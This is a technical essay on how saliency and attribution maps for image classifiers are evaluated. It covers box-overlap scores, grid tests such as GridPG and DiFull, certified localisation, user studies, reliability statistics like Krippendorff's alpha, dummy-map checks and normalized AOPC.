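Benchmarks seldom test theirs, and the error can change a ranking. Suppose that 60% of the evidence a network used lies in the box, and that methods P, Q and R have energy shares of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85. Q is closest to the truth, while P and R are both off by 0.25, but box overlap puts R first. A higher energy share is an improvement only until it reaches the share of the evidence that is really in the box. (The example simplifies matters by treating that share as a single number, which different attribution methods would define differently.)

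### Background, outlines and centred boxes

The maps from *Analyzing Classifiers* show what the two classifiers used for three of the classes. The table also gives each classifier's average precision (a standard measure of accuracy) in percent.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9, mainly the water below the boat | 77.2, the boat |
| Horse | 80.5, mainly a copyright tag in the corner | 81.6, the horse |
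| Sheep | 49.6, wool texture and some grass | 74.0, the outline of the sheep |

The Fisher classifier and the neural network are almost equally accurate on horses. When Bach and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a picture, the Fisher classifier's map changed completely and the neural network's hardly changed, so the Fisher classifier had probably been using the tag as evidence. Its map would have an energy share close to zero in a box test, because the tag is nowhere near the horse. An edge detector would score much higher on the same picture, and a benchmark would rank it above a map that had exposed a serious fault in the classifier.

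The sheep cause a different problem because the neural network uses mainly their contour. Their maps illustrate a warning by Samek and colleagues, in the paper that introduced AOPC, that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask. Suppose the box covers 20% of the image, and a faithful map marks only an outline that fills 15% of the box. The map's energy share is 1.0, but its top-n share is only about 0.30 with random tie-breaking. A high top-n share or IoU therefore requires the network to use nearly all of the object.

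Maps that ignore the network can also score well on box overlap. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) includes a centred rectangle covering half the image in a localisation test on ImageNet, alongside maps that explain GoogLeNet. The test draws the tightest box around each thresholded map and counts an error unless the box's IoU with an annotated box is above 0.5.

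| Map | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 36.9% |
| Gradient | 41.7% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Centred rectangle | 46.3% |
| Class activation mapping (CAM) | 48.1% |
| LRP | 57.8% |
| Whole image | 59.7% |

The centred rectangle beats both LRP and CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, because ImageNet's objects tend to be centred. LRP barely beats a box around the whole image. This probably reflects the test more than LRP, since a few stray pixels near the edges are enough to stretch the tightest box around the highlighted pixels across the picture.

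Dabkowski and Gal also found a less obvious way that a map can fail to depend on the requested class. Their method trains a second network to produce a map for any class the user requests. At first, they requested only the correct class during training, and the second network learned to mark the dominant object whatever the request. They fixed this by requesting a wrong class in 30% of the training cases and penalising any non-blank map for it. A box test on photographs of a single labelled object would not have revealed the fault, because the dominant object is the right answer there.

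### Grids of several images

A picture containing several classes can reveal that fault. In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, the evaluator joins photographs of different classes into a grid and computes a map of the whole grid for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell. This is energy share with the cell as the box and negative scores set to zero.

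Using a whole photograph as the box has several advantages. If the network recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map still scores well because the snow is in the husky's cell. It also means nobody has to draw boxes. In a two-by-two grid, the chance score is always 0.25. A blob in the centre of the grid gets exactly that score, and a method that marks every prominent object gets about the same.

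GridPG still doesn't guarantee that the evidence for a class is in that class's cell. The network processes the whole grid and pools the results into one score per class, so any cell can contribute. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, where covering either dog changes the score for the breed in the upper left. A faithful map has to mark both dogs, which lowers its GridPG score.

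To reduce this problem, Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. Photographs with evidence for another class can still pass this filter, because a confidence of 0.99 only requires the winning logit to lead the others by roughly 5. For example, a photograph with a logit of 12 for husky can pass even if its logit for another breed is 7. The features behind that 7 can still contribute to the other breed's logit when the husky sits next to that breed in a grid.

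In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the experiments to seven convolutional networks, using two-by-two grids and generating 2,000 maps per method for each test. Gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localised poorly when they scored input pixels. Positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM did well, but it is normally computed at the last convolutional layer and so explains only the last part of the network. At that layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead came from the layer rather than the method.

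Blurring had a similar effect. On the network VGG19, Integrated Gradients maps of the input image overtook Grad-CAM after smoothing with a kernel 257 pixels wide, partly because GridPG counts only positive scores. If the positive and negative noise in a wrong cell total +5 and −5, the +5 counts against the map, but smoothing first lets the two cancel. The kernel is wider than a 224-pixel cell, so the smoothed map can hardly show which part of a photograph mattered. The benefit of smoothing also depends on the network, as it did not systematically improve gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals between layers.

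LRP scored highly at every layer, but only with a large enough γ, the parameter that controls how much extra weight positive contributions receive on the way back through the network. With γ at 0.01 or below, LRP localised poorly, particularly at the input. Rao and colleagues suggest that suppressing the negative contributions preserves the signs from the last layer, where localisation is already good, down to the pixels. If so, part of LRP's score comes from leaving out some of what the network computed.

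Focus, which Arias-Duart, Parés and Garcia-Gasulla proposed in 2021, closely resembles GridPG. Its mosaics contain two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, and the score is the share of positive attribution on the two target photographs. The chance score is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.25 for GridPG. As in GridPG, all four photographs can influence the output.

### Cutting off the other cells

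Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, to remove that influence. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. The other three photographs then can't affect the output for the upper-left one, so any attribution to them must be wrong. This is a firmer basis for judging attributions than AOPC, in which replacement pixels can still affect the output.

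They also put a second photograph of the target class in the lower right. A method that highlights everything typical of the class will mark it, although it cannot have affected the output. (Under Focus, marking both photographs of the class would be correct.)

Grad-CAM fails here because it averages the gradient over each feature map. For example, a four-cell feature map might have an activation of 4 in both the upper-left and lower-right cells. The gradient is 0.8 in the upper left and 0 in the other three cells, because only the upper-left photograph is connected to the output. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average gradient, 0.2, so both cells get 0.8 and the localisation score is 0.5. Multiplying gradient and activation position by position would give 3.2 and 0, and a score of 1. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, avoids the error.

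RISE also does poorly. Rao and colleagues explain that pixels outside the target cell receive credit when they share a random mask with pixels inside it. More masks would reduce noise but not remove this credit, since RISE gives nearly every pixel a positive score.

Gradient-based methods score nearly perfectly on DiFull because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so DiFull can't rank them against one another. It also doesn't test where attribution falls within the target photograph, so a map that covers the upper-left cell evenly gets a perfect score. Rao and colleagues call good localisation on DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a good method. Even a perfect score isn't quite a guarantee for LRP, because its results can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues show that one can build an equivalent network in which pixels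 with no influence get high scores.

The grids may also be out of distribution for the networks, which are trained on single photographs rather than collages with hard seams. Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull is artificial and offer DiPart as a more natural set-up. DiPart keeps the separate heads, but each also receives a little input from neighbouring photographs wherever its field of view crosses a seam. Its results were very similar to DiFull's, which suggests that the strict separation did little harm. But DiPart uses the same collages, so its results don't show whether the collages resemble normal images closely enough.

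Grid tests also differ from normal use. They measure whether a map identifies the photograph the evidence came from, while a user normally wants to know which part of one photograph mattered. A coarse map can identify the right photograph but be poor at locating the part that mattered. The confidence filter also excludes uncertain predictions, which are often the ones people most want to understand. Grid tests are most useful for finding faults. A method that marks a disconnected husky has made a definite error, and there is no obvious reason why it would stop making that error on ordinary pictures.

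### A certified version of GridPG

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add a guarantee that the localisation score won't change if someone alters the input slightly. They make 100 copies of the grid, each with fresh random noise, and compute a map for every copy. In each map they mark the top $K$% of the pixels. If a statistical test shows that a pixel belongs to the top $K$% with a probability above $\tau = 0.75$, they certify it as important. The procedure can also certify a pixel as unimportant, or abstain. The certified label holds for any change to the input whose Euclidean length is below

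$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Certified GridPG is the number of pixels certified as important in the right cell, divided by the number certified as important in the whole grid.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 26 of its 255 steps exceeds the radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed map, not the original.

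Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five networks, with 100 grids per method. On ResNet-18, LRP, RISE and occlusion localised almost perfectly at $K = 10$. They did worse at higher values of $K$, partly because one cell makes up only 25% of the grid. At $K = 50$, a method whose top pixels are all certified can't score above 0.5. A method can exceed that limit only by abstaining on pixels in the wrong cells.

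The good result for RISE seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, who found that it localised poorly in every setting. The results probably differ because Rao and colleagues added up the scores, which for RISE are positive almost everywhere, while Anani and colleagues use only how the scores rank the pixels.

Methods often did well on only one of robustness and localisation, so readers need both scores to interpret either. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had among the highest shares of certified pixels, yet they localised no better than chance. In such networks, the pooling layer directly after the last layer gives every position the same gradient, so the maps are almost constant and therefore very stable. At the input layer, plain gradients had the highest certified localisation of the backpropagation methods, but almost none of their pixels were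 certified, so that score rests on very few pixels.

Anani and colleagues also deleted the certified pixels by setting them to zero. Deleting the pixels that gradients and Guided Backpropagation had marked at the last layer made the class score fall steeply, even though those maps localised no better than chance. They attribute the fall to damage from the grid-like pattern of the deleted pixels. In this case the localisation test showed that a good result on the removal test was misleading.

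### Synthetic scenes

An evaluator can also generate pictures whose relevant content is known, instead of rewiring the network. Yona and Greenfeld do this by adding one shape to pictures of digits. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-rendered scenes of simple solid objects and a network that answers questions about them. For a question such as "What colour is the small sphere?", the program that made the scene records which object the question is about and which pixels it occupies, so the evaluator can compute energy share and top-n share with an exact mask.

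This removes most of the doubt about backgrounds, because the grey floor has no bearing on the colour of the sphere. Some doubt remains about the other objects, since a network may have to compare the sphere with a larger one to decide that it is small, and a faithful map could then mark both. The program specifies which object the answer depends on, but not how the network reached that answer. DiFull gives a stronger guarantee that certain regions had no influence, but synthetic scenes allow a finer test of which regions did. Success on these scenes, as on other toy pictures, may not carry over to photographs.

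### Overlap scores and human decisions

Even if box overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, it might show which maps help people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay users. Each user saw a picture, the label given by the network ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation. Others saw a map from a salient-object detector, which marks whatever stands out in a picture without using the classifier, or three similar training pictures from the predicted class. The table gives the share of correct decisions over a mix of correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial images.

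| Extra information | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, so the two that depend on the classifier gave no clear advantage over the one that doesn't. A likely reason is that the maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. Such a map overlaps well with the box but doesn't help anyone decide whether a bird is a lorikeet or a bee-eater.

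Nguyen and colleagues then correlated users' accuracy on each image with three overlap scores: the pointing game, IoU, and a binary score for whether IoU exceeded 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs and extremal perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

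These correlations probably understate the true relationship, because accuracy on a single image is noisy. They rest on 150 images per dataset, and some image-map pairs had only two viewers. All the images were also correctly classified, because the boxes belong to the true class. The right answer was therefore always "yes", so the analysis couldn't show whether well-placed maps help people catch mistakes. The experiment compares images within a method, so a method with much better overlap could still be more useful on average. But the experiment provides no evidence for using overlap as a stand-in for usefulness.

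### Conditions for using box overlap

If the goal is to find objects without training on boxes, overlap measures success directly, so there is no need to argue that it reflects relevance. Dabkowski and Gal used it this way. For this task, a method can legitimately exploit photographers' habits.

To measure faithfulness with box overlap, an evaluator needs evidence, independent of the maps, that the network relied on the object in these particular images. Cropping the picture to the box and running the network again shows whether the object is enough for the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal's results allow a rough check of this kind for the centred rectangle. They score a crop by the logarithm of its area minus the logarithm of the class probability, and report averages of 0.645 for the rectangle and 1.366 for the whole image. Without the area term, the average loss is 1.34 for the rectangle,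 slightly below the 1.37 for the whole image. Removing the outer half of the picture therefore did not increase GoogLeNet's average loss, although enlarging the crop may have helped.

An object that is enough for the prediction may still not be what the network used. A photo of a husky in snow might get a high husky score from either the dog or the snow alone. The evaluator should therefore also cover the object, using more than one replacement rule, and check that the class score falls. Images that pass both checks are suitable for a box test of faithfulness. The benchmark should report how many images fail, because a high failure rate means the network often uses something other than the object.

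On the remaining images, a low energy share is evidence against a map, and a high one is evidence for it only if it clearly exceeds the scores of the centred blob and the edge detector on the same images. Top-n share and IoU are less suitable here because a network that relies on the object can use only its outline or its face. None of these scores tests whether the map ranks the pixels within the box correctly, so the evaluator needs a removal test for that.

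## Testing whether a metric ranks methods consistently

A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which for AOPC is faithfulness. It is reliable if it gives consistent results. A metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically by name would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same ranking for every image, network and replacement rule, but that ranking would have nothing to do with faithfulness. A metric whose results vary at random can't accurately measure anything. Evaluators can therefore use a reliability test to reject a metric but not to confirm one. They still rely heavily on such tests, because testing validity directly requires knowing the correct maps.

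### Three tests from psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem, as they can't look up a person's true intelligence to check an intelligence test. Tomsett and colleagues borrow their methods. In the analogy, the network is the person, the attribution methods are a set of tests, and each image is an examiner who gives the network all the tests. The metric marks the results. This leads to three ways of checking a metric:

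- **Inter-rater reliability** is the agreement between images about the ranking of the attribution methods. If it is low, the ranking on one image is a poor guide to the ranking on the next.
- **Inter-method reliability** is the correlation between the scores of two attribution methods across images. If it is high, the same images get high scores whichever method made the maps.
- **Internal consistency** is the correlation between two metrics across maps from one attribution method. If it is low, the metrics are probably measuring different things, even if researchers use both to measure faithfulness.

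Inter-method reliability is the hardest to interpret. If the class score of some pictures drops sharply whatever the evaluator removes, every map of those pictures gets a high AOPC. The scores of different methods will then correlate across pictures even if none of the maps is good.

### Krippendorff's alpha for three images

The usual statistic for agreement between images is Krippendorff's alpha:

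$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

Suppose a metric ranks methods P, Q and R on three images.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
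| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A simple measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two ranks. The three pairs of images give 0, 1 and 1 for P; 1, 1 and 4 for Q; and 1, 0 and 1 for R. The average of these nine values is $D_o = 10/9 \approx 1.11$. The average over all 36 pairs of ranks in the table, whichever method they belong to, is $D_e = 1.5$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 1.11/1.5 \approx 0.26$.

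If the ranking on image 2 had matched the one on image 1, $D_o$ would be 0.44 and alpha would be 0.70. Researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable, so this second set of rankings would be accepted under that threshold, even though Q still ranks ahead of P on one of the three images.

With thousands of images, alpha calculated in this way is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from pairs of images. An alpha of 0.5 means that the rankings from two randomly chosen images correlate at about 0.5 on average.

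### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues applied the three tests to a single convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. They compared gradient saliency, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP, with a Sobel edge detector as a reference. In each of the 10,000 test images, they replaced up to 100 individual pixels, about a tenth of the image, with either the dataset mean or random colours. They also tested Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's faithfulness metric, which alters one pixel at a time, on 100 randomly chosen pixel positions. They did not test any box score.

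In MoRF order, gradient times input had the highest AOPC with mean-colour replacement, and SHAP did with random-colour replacement. In LeRF order, both replacement rules gave the same ranking, which was roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour destroys little information. In MoRF order, the same two methods start with edges, but painting over an edge with the mean colour only changes its contrast, so the network can still use it. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first. Both methods did worse than a random order,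 except on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less, where they did better. The network's confidence was above 0.99 on 59% of the test images.

The table gives alpha for some of the settings.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF AOPC, 20 steps | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
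| MoRF AOPC, 100 steps | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF AOPC, 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF AOPC, 100 steps | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's metric | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha is 0.48, well below 0.65. Even that value depends on including the edge detector, which ranks low on nearly every image with MoRF order. Without it, the highest alpha is 0.37. Alpha therefore depends on the set of methods as well as the metric, and adding a few very poor methods to a benchmark could raise it.

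An average ranking can have little uncertainty even when alpha is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images. Alpha is about 0.01, because knowing the winner on one image is almost no help in predicting the winner on another. But the standard error of the 55% is only half a percentage point, so A clearly wins more often on images of this kind. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, too, the confidence intervals around the average AOPCs were very narrow, even though scores varied widely between images. Low alphas are a serious problem for someone deciding whether to trust the map of a single image, but they matter less to someone choosing a method for a whole dataset. For that choice, the reversal between MoRF and LeRF is more worrying.

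Tomsett and colleagues stress that one model and one task can show only that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Later summaries sometimes drop this caveat. Sarpong and Commey cite the experiment for the claim that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. That is a broad conclusion to draw from five kinds of map on one small network. Their advice to use several metrics and report the disagreements is still sound.

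### Noise in the metric or real differences between images

If the ranking changes from image to image, the metric may be noisy. The experiment provides some evidence for this, because switching from the mean colour to random colours lowered the highest alpha from 0.48 to 0.22 although the images, the network and the maps stayed the same. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the random choice of colours adds noise, but they can't explain why random colours raised alpha from 0.05 to 0.13 in short LeRF runs.

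But the best method may differ from image to image. A plain gradient can miss important features when the class score has levelled off, which is more likely on images the network finds easy. Occlusion with a fixed window should work best on features about the size of the window. If such differences are common, a valid metric would have a low alpha, and a metric with an alpha near 1 would fail to reflect them. Scores in the CIFAR-10 experiment did vary systematically with the class. For example, maps of frogs generally scored better than maps of other classes in MoRF order and worse in LeRF order.

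An evaluator can't separate the two explanations with alpha alone, but can do so by repeating the test on the same image with fresh random colours or a slightly shifted grid of regions. Suppose SHAP beats gradient times input in 19 of 20 repeats on one photograph and loses in 19 of 20 on another. The change in ranking is a stable difference between the photographs, not random noise. It could still be an artefact of the replacement rule, like the grey filling that hid the elephant's flank, so the evaluator should also repeat the test with another rule. The symmetric relevance gain suits this check because it varies less between rules than MoRF or LeRF alone.

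### Agreement between metrics

Internal consistency was also low in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The correlation between AOPC in MoRF and LeRF order ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. The correlation between MoRF AOPC and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's metric ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Even MoRF AOPC scores computed with the two replacement rules had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

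A higher AOPC is better in MoRF order but worse in LeRF order, which affects how the sign of these correlations should be read. If the calculation used raw scores, the 0.77 for SHAP means that images with better MoRF results tended to have worse LeRF results. Images whose class scores fall quickly in both orders would produce this pattern. Subtracting each image's random-order AOPC from its scores before computing the correlation would remove much of this effect.

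A larger comparison has the same difficulty. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight attribution methods on ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG16. They reversed scales where necessary so that higher was always better. On ResNet-50, insertion and deletion then correlated at between −0.64 and −0.72, depending on the attribution method. They call this correlation between metrics "inter-method reliability", so the term means something different in their work. They conclude that the two metrics reflect opposite ideas of a good map. Part of the correlation may come from the images. If the prediction for an image is robust, the class probability stays high in both tests, which counts as good on insertion and bad on deletion.

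The two metrics also disagree on the methods' average scores, so the images can't be the whole explanation. Integrated Gradients came first of eight on deletion and seventh on insertion, while RISE came sixth on deletion and first on insertion. Vandersmissen and Oramas trace this to how concentrated the maps are. When they blurred the SmoothGrad maps, the insertion score improved from 0.387 to 0.565, so insertion strongly favours smooth maps. The deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.101 to 0.109.

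They also varied the settings of each metric. Their averages suggest that the settings affect which method ranks best, although they conclude from high correlations between settings that the effect on rankings is small. Deleting single pixels and deleting 9 by 9 regions, both with the mean colour, gave scores that correlated at 0.89 on average. But Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score with single pixels (0.059), and LRP had the best with regions (0.075). With regions and a blurred filling, SmoothGrad was best. The correlation shows that the same images score high under both settings, which can happen even when the order of the methods changes.

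This comparison also includes a box score, the pointing game with annotated boxes. On ResNet-50, its correlation with insertion was between −0.22 and −0.13, and with deletion between −0.05 and 0.09. The pointing game scores each map only as a hit or a miss, which limits the maximum correlation. If 90% of the maps are hits and the other metric's scores follow a normal distribution, the maximum is about 0.58, so this limit doesn't explain values near zero. Vandersmissen and Oramas therefore advise against using the pointing game to evaluate explanations.

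Whether the metrics agree is less clear for average scores. Across the eight methods, the published averages give the pointing game a rank correlation of 0.50 with insertion and −0.45 with deletion. In Schulz and colleagues' comparison, top-n box share and degradation ranked methods much more similarly, although not identically. Agreement between box overlap and removal tests therefore depends on which version of each an evaluator uses, and on whether the evaluator compares images or methods.

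### High reliability for the wrong reason

Some scores based on object location have much higher alphas than AOPC had on CIFAR-10. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used the same kind of mosaics as Focus. Their precision score is the Focus score, which is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so it doesn't use annotated boxes.

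For eight attribution methods on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, precision had an alpha of 0.71 with ResNet50 and 0.56 with VGG11. Fresz and colleagues also made 200 mosaics of cats and sports cars and 200 of two similar mountain dog breeds. With ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 for the cats and cars but only 0.25 for the dogs. The low value makes sense because a network that can hardly tell the breeds apart has no basis for favouring one pair of photographs, so the differences between methods are mostly due to chance.

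Fresz and colleagues add several scores that also use negative attribution. Sensitivity is the share of the attribution on the target photographs that is positive, and specificity is the share of the attribution on the other photographs that is negative. Only four of the methods produce negative attribution: LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and B-cos (which requires a specially built network). The table gives alpha for these four with ResNet50.

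| Score | Cats and cars | Mountain dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Fresz and colleagues regard the generally higher alphas as an advantage of the additional scores, but the result for the mountain dogs suggests that they may instead reflect each method's own fixed balance of positive and negative scores. Suppose a method spreads its attribution evenly over the mosaic and makes 95% of it positive. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.05 on every mosaic, while its precision is 0.50, no better than chance. B-cos comes close to this, as it produces hardly any negative attribution. An alpha of 0.98 can therefore arise whatever the pictures show, so the ranking can be extremely reliable and still provide little evidence of whether the methods found the right dog.

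A metric's scores should therefore change when something important changes, as well as staying stable otherwise. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) tests both properties with a framework called MetaQuantus. The framework adds noise to either the input image or the network's weights, computes new maps and applies the metric again. The ranking of methods should stay the same under slight noise, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and the scores should get worse under strong noise, which changes the prediction.

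They tested ten metrics, including pixel flipping and two scores that use an annotated object region. The table gives the ImageNet results, with one value for noise in the image and one for noise in the weights (in no particular order). The last column averages four criteria over both kinds of noise, and 1 is the best possible value throughout.

| Metric | Same ranks after slight noise | Worse score after strong noise | Overall |
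|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 and 0.72 | 0.57 and 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Energy share | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.57 and 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Pointing game | 0.90 and 0.94 | 0.20 and 0.03 | 0.54 |

The pointing game had the most stable ranking of the three but hardly reacted when strong noise disrupted the image or the network. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large object regions, which even a poor map can hit, and found that the box scores reacted better on a dataset with smaller boxes. The pointing game's coarse scoring probably contributes too. A map that already misses the object can't score any lower, and if several methods all hit it, slight noise will seldom change their ranks. In a smaller experiment with ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, top-n box share and a similar score did slightly better than energy share, and the pointing game did poorly.

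The overall values need some caution. One of the four criteria is the average p-value from a test of whether slight noise changed the scores, and its ideal value is supposed to be 1. But when there is no real change, p-values normally spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Most metrics scored close to 0.5, so they may have done as well as they could. The pointing game scored 0.69 and 0.87, probably because many of its scores did not change at all. Hedström and colleagues also warn that a reliable metric may still be invalid.

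### Dummy maps and known answers

Maps that ignore the network can partly test whether a metric is valid. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with three dummy maps: random scores, a Sobel filter and a centred blob. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and applied 14 metrics, six of them meant to measure faithfulness. None of the 14 metrics was a box score.

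No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummy maps low for every network and dataset. With ResNet-50, the random map ranked well under both pixel flipping and Selectivity, a version of pixel flipping that removes square patches. A metric of how steadily the class score rises as pixels are restored ranked the centred blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

Selectivity was also the most stable of the six metrics when the replacement colour changed. Its rankings of the methods under any two of the four colour rules had a Kendall's τ above 0.85, whereas τ for pixel flipping was sometimes below 0.2. Removing patches therefore made the ranking much less dependent on colour, but a random map still did well, which checking only the agreement between colours would not have revealed.

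A dummy map can rank well without the metric being at fault, though. If the objects are in the middle of the pictures and the network uses them, a centred blob marks many of the right pixels by luck, and a faithfulness metric should score it somewhat higher for that. The random map is a cleaner test because it has no such advantage.

Another way to test validity is to build images for which the relevant pixels are known. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not help the network identify the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues then measured how similar each attribution map was to the shape's true outline or area, and how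 well each metric's scores correlated with that similarity.

One study tested ten attribution methods on four networks. Its metrics included a combined ROAD score, which fills removed pixels using their neighbours and averages the difference between the class probabilities in LeRF and MoRF order. Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures the fall in class probability, had the lowest correlation with the true maps. ARCC, the study's own metric, had the highest. It combines ROAD with measures of how compact the map is and how little it changes when the method runs again on the masked image. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

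ARCC's lead on the shapes may partly reflect the dataset. Many of the shapes are small, so a score that rewards compact maps has an advantage. The comparison would also penalise a faithful map if the network needed only part of a shape, such as the corners of a square.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One had random scores, and the other two had the same score almost everywhere. The map with a score of 0.5 at nearly every pixel did about as well on Average Drop as real attribution methods, because it only dims the picture. All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD. This fits Stassin and colleagues' results, because their pixel flipping and Selectivity tests remove pixels in only one direction and lack the subtraction that puts a random map at about zero.

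## Comparing scores across models, datasets and tasks

Suppose a benchmark gives SHAP an AOPC of 0.40 on one network and 0.32 on another. To conclude that SHAP explains the first network better, a reader has to know that the same AOPC means the same thing on both networks. Concluding that SHAP would be a good choice for a third network doesn't require this, but SHAP's rank among the other methods has to hold when the network or the images change.

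### Why AOPC has different limits on different models

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses four tiny models to show that the range of possible scores depends on the model. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1.0. Removing an input means setting it to zero.

Two of the models are weighted sums, so their weights are also the correct attributions. One model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the inputs one at a time in the correct order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the second's by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Edin and colleagues average over the removal steps without counting the intact input, so the AOPCs are 0.75 and 0.90. Both maps are perfect, and the second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

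In the other two models, the inputs work in pairs, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. The OR model keeps a pair's contribution as long as one of the two inputs remains, much as a network may need only one of two dogs in a photograph. The AND model loses the contribution as soon as either input is gone. Trying every removal order gives these limits:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
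|---|---|---|
| Sum, spread-out weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum, concentrated weights | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible map of the AND model scores higher than the best possible map of the OR model.

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) measures where a score lies between the two limits for the same model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

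Suppose model X has limits of 0.10 and 0.60, and a map of it gets an AOPC of 0.40. The normalised score is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Model Y has limits of 0.05 and 0.35, and its map gets an AOPC of 0.32, so the normalised score is 0.27/0.30, or 0.90. Model X's map has the higher raw score, but model Y's map is much closer to the best that any removal order could achieve for its model.

The paper's formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. The accompanying algorithm correctly subtracts the lower limit. The code can divide by the number of steps or by that number plus one, as long as it uses the same divisor for the score and both limits, because the factor then cancels.

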